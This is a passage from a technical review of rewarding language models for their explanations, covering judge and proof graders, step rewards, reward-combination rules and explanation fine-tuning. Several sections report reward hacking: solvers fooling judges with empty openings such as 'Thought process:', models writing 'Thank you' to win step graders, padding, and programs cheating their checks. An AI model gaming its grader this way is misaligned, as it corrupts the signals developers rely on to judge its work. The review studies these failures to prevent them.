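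| 30 billion parameters | Both rewards | 87.1% | 82.0% |

They then used the larger judges to train an assistant. The assistant scored 69.1% on creative writing when trained with the judge that had been trained on both rewards, and 62.0% when trained with the other judge. On a set of hard prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping margins of error.

This is good evidence that grading a judge's reasons can improve its verdicts, but it is less clear why. The judge may have gained better habits of reasoning, but it also learned from the annotators' points, which contain much more information than a single preference. The judge with only an outcome reward never learned from those points, so the extra information could explain some of the gain. The method also depends on people writing their reasons for each example, and Wang and colleagues doubt that current models can replace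 them.

### A proof grader and a check on its criticisms

Many proof problems have no final answer for a program to check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeekMath-V2* how DeepSeek trained one model to grade proofs, then used it to train another to write them. The grader uses the same rules for every problem. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a proof that is generally right but has minor errors or gaps gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw gets 0. A proof that cites a result from a paper must also prove that result to get full marks.

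Mathematicians marked a sample of model-written proofs according to these rules, and DeepSeek trained the grader to describe any flaws and predict the mark. The grader's reward was 1 minus the difference between its predicted mark and the mathematicians' mark. Like other outcome rewards, this does not check the reasoning, so the grader can earn the full reward by giving 0 to a proof that deserves 0, even if the flaw it describes does not exist.

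DeepSeek therefore trained a second grader, which it calls a meta-verifier, to check whether the flaws the first grader reported exist and justify the mark. Mathematicians also supplied the training labels for this grader. DeepSeek then multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's score. The average quality of the first grader's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its marks were as accurate as before. But these quality scores came from the second grader, which the first had been trained to score well with, so independent marking by people would be stronger evidence.

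The model that writes proofs, the prover, also has to mark its own work. Shao and colleagues had found that it tended to call its proofs correct even when the grader could easily find flaws. They used the reward

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

where s is the grader's mark for the proof, s′ is the mark that the prover gives itself, and m is a score for the quality of its self-assessment. If m is 1, the rewards are:

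| Grader's mark | Prover's own mark | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Being honest about its proof always raises the prover's score, but writing a better proof raises it more, so the prover can't score well by writing bad proofs and admitting they are bad. As with OpenAI's confessions, admitting a flaw does not lower the score for the work itself. The prover also sees the scoring rules, so it can look for flaws and fix them before it finishes.

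As the prover improved, its mistakes became subtler and took mathematicians longer to find, so DeepSeek gradually automated the labelling. The first grader analyses each proof many times, and the second checks every analysis that reports a flaw. If the second grader confirms enough of the analyses with the lowest mark, the proof gets that mark. If it confirms no flaws, the proof gets 1. DeepSeek discards the remaining cases or sends them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely. DeepSeek says that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but if the first grader never notices a proof's flaw, the proof will be labelled 1, and the next version of the grader will learn from that label.

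The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the top human score was 90. Mathematicians marked these proofs. The results show that grading by a model can support very strong proof writing. They don't show how much the grading contributed, because DeepSeek did not train a comparable model without it and the competition runs used a great deal of computation. For each problem, the model started with 64 proofs, analysed each one 64 times and improved them over as many as 16 rounds.

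### A small prover trained with checklists

In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a prover with only 4 billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, then used reinforcement learning on olympiad problems, each with a seven-point marking scheme written by Gemini 3 Pro. The schemes list results that earn points, claims that earn nothing and mistakes that lose points. For example, one scheme gives four points for proving that a sequence is bounded, and caps the total at five for some incomplete proofs.

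Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on one set of proof problems from 33.3% to 44.9%, but barely changed its score on another (39.5% to 40.0%). Its accuracy on olympiad problems with a final answer rose from 57.5% to 67.5%, although it had not trained on problems that only ask for an answer. Part of this gain may have come from shorter responses, since the model often ran out of space after the imitation stage and reinforcement learning made it write less. Qu and colleagues did not compare the result with answer-only training.

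They also tested different instructions for the grader. A grader that marks every solution to a problem one point too low does no harm, because the advantage depends only on how solutions to the same problem compare. They therefore subtracted each problem's average mark before measuring errors. On solutions that people had marked, the average error was 1.21 points when the grader had to follow the marking scheme strictly, 1.43 when it could treat the scheme as advice, and 1.56 with a simple prompt from earlier work. In a separate test, adding a reference proof raised the chosen grader's error slightly, from 1.19 to 1.26, perhaps because a good checklist already contains what the grader needs from the proof.

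An experienced evaluator read some of the finished model's proofs and found no clear attempts to exploit the grader used in testing. The grader's marks were occasionally a little too high, and on one olympiad problem it gave a high mark to a long calculation that the evaluator considered wrong.

### How judge models go wrong

Judges can fail in much cruder ways. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which a judge compared a solver's responses with a reference answer. Training collapsed, and the solver began to write almost nothing except openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge marked as correct.

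They then tried ten responses that contained no answer on a range of judges from 2024 and 2025, including some of the leading models of the time. Some judges accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer more than 60% of the time, and even a single colon or a blank space was sometimes accepted. Larger judges were often easier to fool than medium-sized ones. Having the judge reason first, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, did not reliably help.

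Two remedies did work. One was to give the judge only the response and the reference answer, without the question. This doesn't suit grading explanations, because a grader can't assess reasoning without knowing the problem. The other was to add examples of empty text to the judge's training data. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 worked solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, which usually just restates the task, and labelled them all as wrong. After training on these and 160,000 ordinary examples, the judges almost never accepted an empty response, including kinds not in the training data, and remained about as accurate on normal responses.

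A checklist grader may be harder to fool with empty text, since it has to find particular steps before it can award points, but Zhao and colleagues did not test one. Such graders are more likely to be fooled by text that looks like the required step but doesn't establish it.

Plausible but flawed arguments still mislead the strongest judges. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, collected 888 model-written proofs at university level and had mathematicians mark them. They then asked leading models whether each proof was valid, and checked whether the reasons matched the mathematicians' analysis:

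| Judge | Accepts valid proofs | Rejects flawed proofs | Rejects flawed proofs for the right reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

These rates are probably worse than they would be on ordinary proofs, because the team favoured proofs on which another judge had been inconsistent. Even so, a prover trained with one of the more lenient judges would often get full marks for a flawed proof. GPT-5.5, a strict judge, rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them over trivial matters such as a conventional omission or a choice of notation. A prover trained with it might learn to spell out details that mathematicians don't need.

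Models that were better at writing proofs tended to reject more flawed ones, but skill at writing proofs did not make a model a good judge overall. Kong and colleagues therefore trained their own judge, starting from a model with 35 billion parameters. It rejected 67.3% of flawed proofs when they rewarded only its verdicts and 72.1% when they also rewarded its reasons. It accepted about the same share of valid proofs either way. This is consistent with the Qwen team's results, but the test contained only 94 proofs, so the difference is a handful of proofs at most.

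Training on more labelled proofs, including corrected versions of flawed ones, improved the judge further. The team then ran the judge eight times on each proof and accepted only proofs that passed every time. It rejected 85.0% of flawed proofs, up from 77.0%, and still accepted 79.4% of valid ones, down from 81.4%.

Those figures imply that the judge tends to repeat its mistakes. If the eight runs had been independent, only about 19% of valid proofs (0.814⁸) and almost no flawed ones would have passed all of them, but 15% of the flawed proofs did. Running the same judge more times is unlikely to catch many of these, and a prover that learned to write such proofs would keep earning full marks.

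## Combining the explanation grade with the reward for the answer

When a problem has a known answer, a developer doesn't have to choose between an outcome reward and an explanation grade. But training needs a single advantage for each response, so the developer needs a rule for combining the two scores. The rule matters most when they disagree, as they do for B and C below:

| Response to "Simplify 16/64" | Answer | Outcome reward | Explanation grade |
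|---|---|---|---|
| A: divides top and bottom by 16 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.9 |
| B: cancels the 6s | 1/4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| C: divides by 16, but takes 64 ÷ 16 to be 5 | 1/5 | 0 | 0.7 |
| D: guesses | 1/6 | 0 | 0.1 |

"Normalising" a score below means putting it through the usual advantage calculation. Seven possible rules give these advantages:

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
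| Grade alone | +1.27 | −0.82 | +0.67 | −1.12 |
| Product of the two | +1.69 | −0.20 | −0.74 | −0.74 |
| Equal-weight average | +1.40 | +0.34 | −0.42 | −1.32 |
| Answer, plus the grade if the answer is right | +1.38 | +0.52 | −0.95 | −0.95 |
| Normalise answer and grade separately, then add | +2.27 | +0.18 | −0.33 | −2.12 |
| The same, but normalise the grade among right answers only | +2.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

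Rewarding only the answer reinforces B as strongly as A. Rewarding only the grade makes B less likely but reinforces C, whose answer is wrong. Multiplying the two also makes B slightly less likely, because B's score of 0.2 is below the group's mean of 0.275, but it gives C no credit for its mostly good working.

Averaging gives C some credit but still favours B, though C would score higher if the grade counted for more than two-thirds of the reward. When the two scores are normalised separately, B gets +1 for its answer and −0.82 for its explanation, which nearly cancel. C's scores also nearly cancel, with the signs reversed.

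*GDPO* (2026) proposes normalising each reward separately because adding the rewards first can lose information. Suppose one of two responses earns nothing. The totals are 0 and 1 if the other response earns one reward, and 0 and 2 if it earns both. Normalising the totals gives the same advantages in either case, whereas normalising each reward before adding them makes the advantages twice as large when the response earns both.

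The advantages also depend on the rest of the group. If A had failed too and B were the only right answer, B's product would be 0.2 and the other three would be 0. B's advantage would then be +1.73, the same as a perfect solution would have received in its place. Multiplying therefore does not discourage unsound reasoning on problems that the model can only get right that way.

A small weight on the grade can also have a large effect. Suppose all four answers are right, the grades are the same as before, and the grade counts for a tenth of the reward. The rewards are then 0.99, 0.92, 0.97 and 0.91, but dividing by their small standard deviation gives the same advantages as using the grade alone. A developer who gives an unreliable grader little weight may therefore rely on it heavily once the model gets most problems right.

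### When the grade is easier to earn than the answer

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that combining two rewards with a rule that treats them alike can drive a model away from the harder one. In the simplest case, no response can earn both. If the model succeeds 30% of the time when it tries for the right answer and always succeeds when it tries for the second reward, it earns an average of 0.3 for the first and 1 for the second. In their simplified version of training, the model ends up pursuing only the second reward, even if it starts out mostly trying for the answer.

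They saw the same drift in language models rewarded for both answering mathematics problems correctly and keeping responses short. A model trained on the sum of the two rewards was asked for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21, and it wrote only that the answer was 1, when the correct answer is 4. Normalising the rewards separately did not prevent the problem, and lowering the weight of the reward for brevity only delayed it.

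Their remedy is to give the second reward only when the answer is right, as in the fifth row of the table. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way reached a Pass@4 of 58.1%, compared with 22.0% when the two rewards were added. Its responses were still 44% shorter than those of a model trained only on answers.

Li and colleagues tested rewards such as brevity rather than explanation grades. A model can be brief without solving anything, whereas a good explanation usually helps it reach the answer. The theorem applies most directly to a grader that gives high marks to polished but wrong solutions. *ReCode* (2025) describes this problem in programming. When the reward simply added a grade for reasoning, the model could raise that grade without writing better code, so *ReCode* counts the grade only when the code passes its tests.

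*Right in the Right Way* (2026) compares adding the two rewards with multiplying them. Its second reward comes from a model whose task is to distinguish the solver's output from human examples. The choice made little difference for fixing bugs, but a large difference on a programming task where cheating was easy to learn. The model could recognise the cheating, so multiplying reduced the reward to zero, while adding still gave a cheating program the reward for passing the check.

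Multiplying the explanation grade by the answer reward keeps the reward dependent on a correct answer, but it may not improve accuracy much. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 mathematics problems. A judge model graded each solution 0, 0.5 or 1. The best accuracy on OlympiadBench was 46.3% with the answer reward alone and 46.7% when it was multiplied by the grade.

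Their own rule, the last row of the table, reached 51.3%. It compares the explanations of right answers only with one another, so a good grade can't raise the reward for a wrong answer. Across five models, this rule raised average accuracy on six tests by 3 to 5 percentage points compared with training on answers.

The reason for the improvement is less clear. Tan and colleagues partly attribute the product's weak result to groups where every answer is right, but in those groups the product equals the grade, so the two rules give identical advantages. The rules differ only in groups with both right and wrong answers. For example, if two answers are right, with grades of 1 and 0.5, and two are wrong, the right answers' advantages differ by 1.2 with the product and by 2 with the newer rule.

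That extra separation can also magnify the grader's errors. With only two right answers, the grades become +1 and −1 whether they were originally 0.9 and 0.2 or 0.90 and 0.89. A three-level scale reduces this risk because similar explanations will often receive the same grade.

### Why adding up step scores rewards padding

A step grader gives each response several scores, which developers also need to combine. Reinforcement learning usually credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) identify this sum as the main reason step rewards go wrong in training, and propose using the lowest score instead.

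Suppose that a grader scores steps from −1 to 1 and gives 0.9 to a harmless sentence such as "We need to simplify this fraction":

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.8, 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Wrong division | 0.8, −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Wrong division after three harmless sentences | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, −0.6 | 2.9 | −0.6 |

With summing, three empty sentences lift the wrong solution above the correct one. They do nothing for its lowest score.

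In Cheng and colleagues' method, the worst step and every step before it receive the lowest score, while later steps receive zero. In practice they use a smooth approximation that multiplies each step score r by a weight:

weight of step i = exp(−r_i/T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/T)

A small T puts almost all the weight on the worst step. With their setting of 0.1, the wrong division in the table would determine almost the whole score.

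A test of this idea used a grader trained on the human step labels in PRM800K. One wrong solution from training began with three steps of general planning, which the grader scored highly, and then contained several mistakes. Summing the grader's scores gave the first step a total of 2.54, so training would make such planning more likely. The model could then learn to plan at length without solving anything.

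Training with summed scores collapsed after about 25 updates, even when the team added an outcome reward for a tenth of the problems. With the lowest score, training remained stable for more than 200 updates. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests for the best saved version of each model:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6% | 39.5% | 33.5% |
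| Answers | 43.8% | 48.3% | 40.6% |
| Lowest step score | 45.6% | 49.3% | 40.3% |
| Lowest step score, plus answers for 10% of problems | 47.6% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

Combining step grades with an outcome reward on only about 800 problems with known answers did better than using an outcome reward alone on all 8,000 problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, nearly all of this lead came from one test, AMC23, where accuracy was 82.5% with both rewards and 60.0% with either alone. Averaged over the other four tests, the combination was less than one percentage point ahead. The other two models' gains were spread more evenly across the tests.

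A model can also exploit a reward based on the lowest step score by writing very little, since an extra step can lower that score but never raise it. After about 270 updates, the model trained on step grades alone began to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing. The grader gave these replies high scores because it scored each step without information about whether a solution would follow. Known answers for a tenth of the problems were enough to prevent this.

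### Using step grades only when every answer is wrong

*VeriGate*, published in May 2026, limits its step grader's influence by using it only when every answer in a group is wrong. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, it uses the outcome reward alone, so responses A to D get advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, and B's bad reasoning goes uncorrected. If all the answers are right, the model learns nothing from the group.

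Besides rewarding false positives, an outcome reward gives a model nothing to learn from when all its attempts at a problem are wrong. At the start of training, this was true of 46% of the MATH training problems for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A step grader can still identify the more promising attempts at these problems.

For step j of response i, *VeriGate* adds up the scores from that step to the end and compares the total with those of all other steps in the group:

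c_ij = r_ij + r_i(j+1) + … + r_i(last)

A_ij = (c_ij − mean(c)) / std(c)

The paper proves that the advantages stay the same if a writing habit raises or rescales every total for a problem equally. But padding one response would not affect all the totals equally. If the step scores are positive, extra steps give the early part of a response larger totals, so this method may still reward padding when every answer is wrong.

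The paper reports relative improvements averaging about 20% and 12% across six tests for its two models. Average accuracy rose by 3.0 percentage points for the smaller model (from 24.8% to 27.8%) and by 1.6 points for the larger one (from 42.0% to 43.6%). More than two-thirds of the smaller model's gain came from a single test. Dr. GRPO, another method that uses only answers, averaged 26.6% with the smaller model.

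The gate mattered more than how steps were scored. Without it, the smaller model's average fell from 27.8% to 21.7%. A simpler grader that multiplied the step scores averaged 10.0% without the gate and 26.7% with it.

### Tying each checklist item to a step

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* that a single advantage rewards or penalises every step of a response equally, whether the advantage comes from the answer or a checklist. In 1,000 solutions from an 8-billion-parameter model, a judge found that 18.2% of the steps in solutions with right answers were wrong, while 49.9% of the steps in solutions with wrong answers were correct.

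The second figure depends on how the judge treats mistakes. The judge was told to assume that the earlier steps were correct, so it could count a step as correct if it followed properly from a mistake. Uesato and colleagues would have labelled every step after the first major mistake as incorrect.

To give each step its own reward, Xie and colleagues had GPT-5 solve each problem several times, compare its right and wrong attempts, and write a checklist of about seven or eight items. One problem is to find xy + 1/(xy), given that x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4. Its checklist includes a reward for multiplying the two equations to get 12, a warning against leaving out the 2 that appears when the product is expanded, and a bonus for finding the value without solving for x and y.

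During training, a judge model decides which items apply to a response and which step each one belongs to. The program adds up the points for each step and compares the total with those for the same-numbered step in other responses. It then adds this step advantage to the usual one for the answer:

advantage within step k = answer advantage + (step k's points − mean for step k) / standard deviation for step k

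Suppose that two of four responses have the right answer, which gives each of those two an answer advantage of +1. One of them falls into a listed trap in its second step and loses 1 point, while the other three responses each earn 0.2 points for their second step. The step advantages are −1.73 for the response that fell into the trap and +0.58 for the other three. Adding the answer advantage of +1 to −1.73 gives −0.73 for the step with the trap, so the trap becomes less likely even though the response as a whole still gets credit for its answer.

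The comparison works best when the responses follow similar plans, because otherwise the second step of one may correspond to the third step of another. It also depends on the judge matching items to steps correctly. The judge agreed with human annotators 89.3% of the time on whether a response satisfied an item, and 80.7% of the time on which step the item matched.

The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests. DAPO is an improved way of training on answers, and Xie and colleagues used the same settings for their own method:

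| Training | 8 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 54.6% |
| Answers, basic method | 58.5% | 61.7% |
| Answers, DAPO | 67.3% | 72.3% |
| Checklist score for the whole response | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| Checklist items tied to steps | 72.5% | 75.8% |

Tying checklist items to steps raised accuracy by 3.6 points for the smaller model and 2.8 for the larger one. Both versions used the same checklists and judge, so this is fairly good evidence that the placement of the reward matters. With two other judges, the gain fell to about 2 points. On four programming tests, the gain was between 0.2 and 1.5 points.

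Normalising the answer and checklist rewards separately contributed little. When the team merged the two rewards before assigning them to steps, the smaller model still averaged 72.1%. But when the team stopped comparing each step across responses, average accuracy fell to 56.8%, because the model put all its work into one "Step 1" that could collect every checklist point.

Xie and colleagues also checked the reasoning on the 2025 AIME. The share of solutions with a right answer and no wrong steps rose from 34.5% (10 of 29) with whole-response scores to 46.7% (14 of 30) with step scores. These samples are small, so the results are weak evidence on their own. Most of the improvement seems to come from solving more problems, since only two right answers had a faulty step with whole-response scores and none did with step scores.

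Whole-response scores could reward a model for visibly checking its work, even when the checking made no progress. In one response, the model kept restarting its calculation, used 63 self-correction phrases and ran out of space before giving an answer. Among 960 responses from each model, this kind of endless self-correction appeared in 48.1% with whole-response scores and 26.5% with step scores.

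The team's definition of looping also included repeated headings and duplicated paragraphs. By that definition, the model looped even more before training, in 56.8% of responses, but it used self-correction phrases less than once per response on average. Whole-response training raised that average to 25. With step scores it was 15, which was lower but still far above the level before training.

### An experiment with a very small model

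In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (July 2026), Palandye, Glick and Kaul tried several mixtures of step and answer rewards on GSM8K, using a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. A program compared the calculations in each solution with those in the dataset's reference solution, and the step reward was the share that matched. They also penalised solutions with more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference.

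| Weight on steps | Weight on the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 61.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 49.3% |
| 0% | 100% | 53.8% |

Rewarding only the steps gave the best accuracy, nearly ten points above rewarding only the answer. The 10/90 mixture did worse than either, which Palandye and colleagues attribute to conflict between the two rewards. They trained only one model for each mixture, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

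In the paper's results, step rewards alone led to less valid reasoning than answer rewards alone, and to solutions further from the reference length, although the abstract claims the opposite. On a sample of 45 questions, the reasoning was valid in 22% of solutions (about 10) with step rewards and 40% (about 18) with answer rewards. The number of steps differed from the reference by an average of 6.5 with step rewards and 3.6 with answer rewards. The model trained on step rewards even produced a smaller share of matching steps on this sample, 64% compared with 77%.

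The 90/10 mixture looks better overall. Its accuracy was only 2.6 points lower than with steps alone, and its reasoning was valid in 60% of the sample. This is enough to justify testing the mixture again, but not to recommend that weight, because the result comes from so few questions and one training run.

### Why explanation grades alone sometimes work

Palandye and colleagues could score steps reliably because they already knew the correct intermediate numbers, whereas a learned grader is easier to exploit. The last calculation in a GSM8K solution usually gives the final answer, so their step reward also partly rewarded right answers.

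The grading standard also matters. Mang and colleagues successfully trained a model using only scores from checklists written for each problem. *TRACE* (2026) reports that rewarding only the structure of an argument reduced the reasoning to a single claim with minimal evidence. Controlling the length produced well-structured reasoning that had little to do with the facts. Adding a reward for the answer largely fixed this.

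A grader that has a reference solution can still be exploited, however. Tan and colleagues gave their judge a reference solution to every problem, but the judge gave each response a single grade on a three-level scale. With this grade as the only reward, accuracy on OlympiadBench rose to 44.0% over the first 300 updates, not far below the best result from rewarding only the answer. The solutions then grew longer, and accuracy eventually fell to 2.4% while the grades approached the maximum. A long wrong solution that got partial marks could have a positive advantage, so training made such solutions more likely.

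The timing of the collapse may explain some of the disagreement between studies. Tan and colleagues would have reported a near-success if they had stopped after 300 updates. Cheng and colleagues' model also did well before it began writing "Thank you", and their accuracy figures come from the best version saved during training. A short experiment, or one that reports only the best version, can miss a collapse that would matter in a longer run.

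The amount that training can change a model may also matter. In the *VeriGate* experiments, training on the product of step scores reduced the smaller model's average accuracy to 10.0%, compared with 24.8% when it was trained on answers alone. The larger model averaged 40.9% with step scores and 42.0% with answers alone. But the team updated all the weights of the smaller model and only a small set of added weights in the larger one, so it is hard to tell whether the larger model was more robust because of its size.

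Other failures have less to do with length. *PRPO* (2026) suggests that fluctuating step scores can give a model conflicting signals and cause an early collapse. When Wang and colleagues at Qwen rewarded a judge model only for its reasons, it began to give verdicts that contradicted those reasons.

A second grader not used in training can help detect such problems. *VeriGate* scored solutions to hard problems with its training grader and a separate one. The model trained only on the product of step scores averaged 0.51 with the training grader but 0.03 with the other. The model trained with *VeriGate*'s method averaged 0.20 and 0.14. Both models got fewer than 2% of the answers right, so a developer who looked only at the training grader would have thought the first model was reasoning much better.

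## Correcting explanations and training on the corrected text

If all four responses to "Simplify 16/64" cancel the 6s, they get the same scores, so every advantage is zero however the grades are combined. A model that divides properly in 1% of its attempts would produce a proper solution in only about 4% of groups of four. A correction avoids this problem by giving the model a better explanation to imitate, even one it would hardly ever write itself.

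Corrections can also keep the good parts of a flawed explanation. *ARES* (Byun, Chun and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence that breaks off halfway. A low score makes the whole sentence less likely, including anything useful in it. Training on a version completed by a stronger model keeps the useful part.

One method alternates between reinforcement learning on scored explanations and fine-tuning on corrected ones. In the first stage, Claude 3 Haiku scores each sentence of an explanation from 0 to 1 for how much it helps to solve the problem, and a program subtracts 0.5 so that unhelpful sentences receive negative rewards. Haiku then corrects the trained model's explanations, changing only what needs to change, and the researchers fine-tune the model on the corrected text. On illustrated science questions, GPT-4o preferred the new explanations to those of the original models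 in 70% of comparisons for a model with 251 million parameters and 74% for one with 790 million. Answer accuracy rose by an average of 2.5% across two datasets. These figures measure the combined effect of both stages, and the reinforcement learning had itself introduced some of the faults that Haiku corrected, such as repeated and unfinished sentences.

### Where the better explanations come from

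The oldest source is people. Annotators explain the right answer to each training problem, and fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce their text. It does this by reducing the loss

−Σ log π(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))

where x is the problem, y_t is the t-th token of the answer and explanation, and π is the probability that the model gives that token after the ones before it. Every token counts equally, so with a one-word answer and a forty-word explanation, nearly all the loss comes from the explanation.

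Human explanations are expensive, and automatic signals don't fully replace them. In *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2021) trained a small model to answer questions about a document and pick out the sentences that supported its answer. They used people's choices of sentences as training labels, and also rewarded properties that a program can measure, such as picking the same sentences when a few words of the document are hidden. The best of these rewards raised the F1 score for agreement with people by up to 2.5 points. However, these properties can hold even when a model relies on the wrong sentences, and without the human labels the model's choices agreed poorly with people's.

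The model itself is a cheaper source of training text. Developers have it attempt each problem several times, then fine-tune it on the attempts that reach the right answer. They can repeat the process with the new model. In *Math-Shepherd*, this kind of training raised accuracy only slightly.

On problems that the model never gets right, the filter leaves nothing to train on. Developers can then put the right answer in the prompt, ask for an explanation that leads to it, and remove the answer from the prompt before training. This encourages the model to work backwards. If the prompt gives 1/4 as the answer for 16/64, the model may reach it by cancelling the 6s. If the prompt gives 13/32 for 26/64, the model may cancel the 6s, get 2/4 and write 13/32 anyway, which is a miracle step. Checking the final answer can't catch either error, because the prompt supplied that answer. Zhong and colleagues'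 reference solutions have the same weakness.

The remaining method is critique and revision. A person or a model writes down what is wrong with an explanation, and the model uses that criticism to rewrite it.

### One explanation from draft to training example

Here is how this might work for the solution that cancels the 6s:

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Draft | Both numbers contain a 6. Striking out the 6s leaves 1/4. |
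| Critique | The answer is right, but striking out a digit is not division. The same method turns 26/64 into 2/4, when the correct answer is 13/32. Look for a number that divides both 16 and 64. |
| Revision | 16 divides both numbers. 16 ÷ 16 = 1 and 64 ÷ 16 = 4, so the fraction is 1/4. |
| Training example | The question "Simplify 16/64", followed by the revision alone |

The training text leaves out the draft and the critique because the model will have neither when it is given a new fraction. Suppose training raises the probability that the model gives to the opening "16 divides both numbers" from 10% to 60%.

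Cancelling becomes less likely only because the probabilities of all possible openings must add up to 1. The training example doesn't explain why cancelling is wrong, because this version of the procedure discards the critique, which explained it with a counterexample. A developer who wants the model to catch its own mistakes could keep all three texts as one training example, though the model might then learn to make the mistake first.

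The revision also needs checking. The draft already had the right answer, so comparing answers can't show whether the revision is better. A careless rewrite might say "cancel the common factor of 6", which sounds more mathematical but is equally wrong. A step grader or a checklist could catch this error, so corrections still need a good grader.

### What the filter by right answer lets through

A filter that checks only answers removes unsound explanations when they lead to wrong answers. With p, α and β as in Wen and colleagues' theorem (the share of sound explanations, and the chances that sound and unsound ones reach the right answer), the sound share after filtering is

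p′ = pα / (pα + (1 − p)β)

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of a sound explanation by α/β. The table starts with 30% sound explanations and α = 0.9, as before. It assumes that the model learns to reproduce the filtered mixture exactly and that α and β stay the same:

| Sound explanations | Unsound reasoning rarely works (β = 0.2) | The model can recall most answers (β = 0.85) |
|---|---|---|
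| Before training | 30% | 30% |
| After one round | 66% | 31% |
| After two rounds | 90% | 32% |
| After ten rounds | Almost 100% | 43% |

Most of the training text in the second column is still unsound after ten rounds. Developers can improve on this by also selecting among the responses that reach the right answer, as Xiong and colleagues did with their step judge.

Explanations from a stronger model can cause the same problem. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (Xie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) studies small models trained on larger models' reasoning. Some of that reasoning doesn't support its answer or adds nothing to it, and the small model then learns to connect questions with answers directly. The paper's method includes a training task in which the model learns from mistakes, and it weights each example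 according to the model's combined loss on the reasoning and the answer. This helped both on problems like the training data and on different ones.

### Training with a planted cue

*Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues* (Ludan, Meng and colleagues, 2023) tests whether training on explanations makes a model less likely to rely on shortcuts. The researchers built training sets in which an irrelevant feature always appeared with a particular label. For example, if every true claim in a fact-checking set is in the present tense and every false one is in the past, a model could get every training example right by looking only at the tense. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on labels alone and another on labels with written explanations, then tested both on data where the feature no longer predicted the label.

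Both kinds of training left models that lost accuracy without the cue, but those trained on explanations lost less. For GPT-3, the differences were:

| Task | Reduction in the accuracy drop, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| ComVE: decide which of two statements makes sense | 1.2 |
| CREAK: judge whether a claim is true | 9.1 |
| e-SNLI: decide whether one sentence follows from another | 15.4 |
| SBIC: judge whether a post is offensive | 6.5 |

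A model can have a smaller drop without being more accurate on the test. One that falls from 75% to 60% has half the drop of one that falls from 90% to 60%, but both score 60% on the test. The benefit was greater for larger models, and the method also worked when a model had written the explanations.

Explanations are unusually likely to help in these experiments. When the cue predicts the label perfectly, a reason such as "Paris is in France" is the only evidence that the label doesn't depend on tense. In ordinary data the cue sometimes fails, so a large enough training set gives the model some evidence against it even without explanations.

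### When explanations make a model less robust

Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, studied shortcuts already in the data. One of their two tasks was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. In the standard training set for this task, the word "sleeping" tends to appear in contradictions, and sentence pairs that share many words tend to be ones where the second follows from the first. The other task was to answer multiple-choice questions that require common sense.

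They trained more than 700 models from six starting models with between 140 million and 774 million parameters, using training sets of different sizes. Some models learned to give only the answer, while others learned to give the answer followed by a human-written explanation. Because the answer comes first, any improvement must come from how training changes the model's weights.

They measured reliance on shortcuts with two specialist test sets and with "hard" examples from the ordinary tests, on which the shortcuts give the wrong answer. For the sentence task, explanations made BART and GPT-2 models more robust when training data were scarce. With more data, explanations made most models less robust on several measures, with the largest BART model the exception. Results for T5 models were mixed, and on one specialist test explanations hurt them regardless of the amount of data. On the common-sense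 questions, most of the gains on hard examples were within the margin of error.

The loss of robustness with more data is harder to explain than a fading benefit. Training on a large set of explanations may come at the expense of learning the task. Ross, Peters and Marasović had seen signs of this in early trials, where models did better if the training data also included a copy of each example without its explanation.

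The content of the explanations mattered too. The team shuffled the explanations among 1,000 training examples, so that each one described the wrong pair of sentences. Average accuracy for the largest BART model was:

| Training text | Ordinary test | Test with small edits that change the answer | Hard examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 84.6% | 71.2% | 73.8% |
| Answers with their own explanations | 85.7% | 73.0% | 75.9% |
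| Answers with shuffled explanations | 84.0% | 69.1% | 71.3% |

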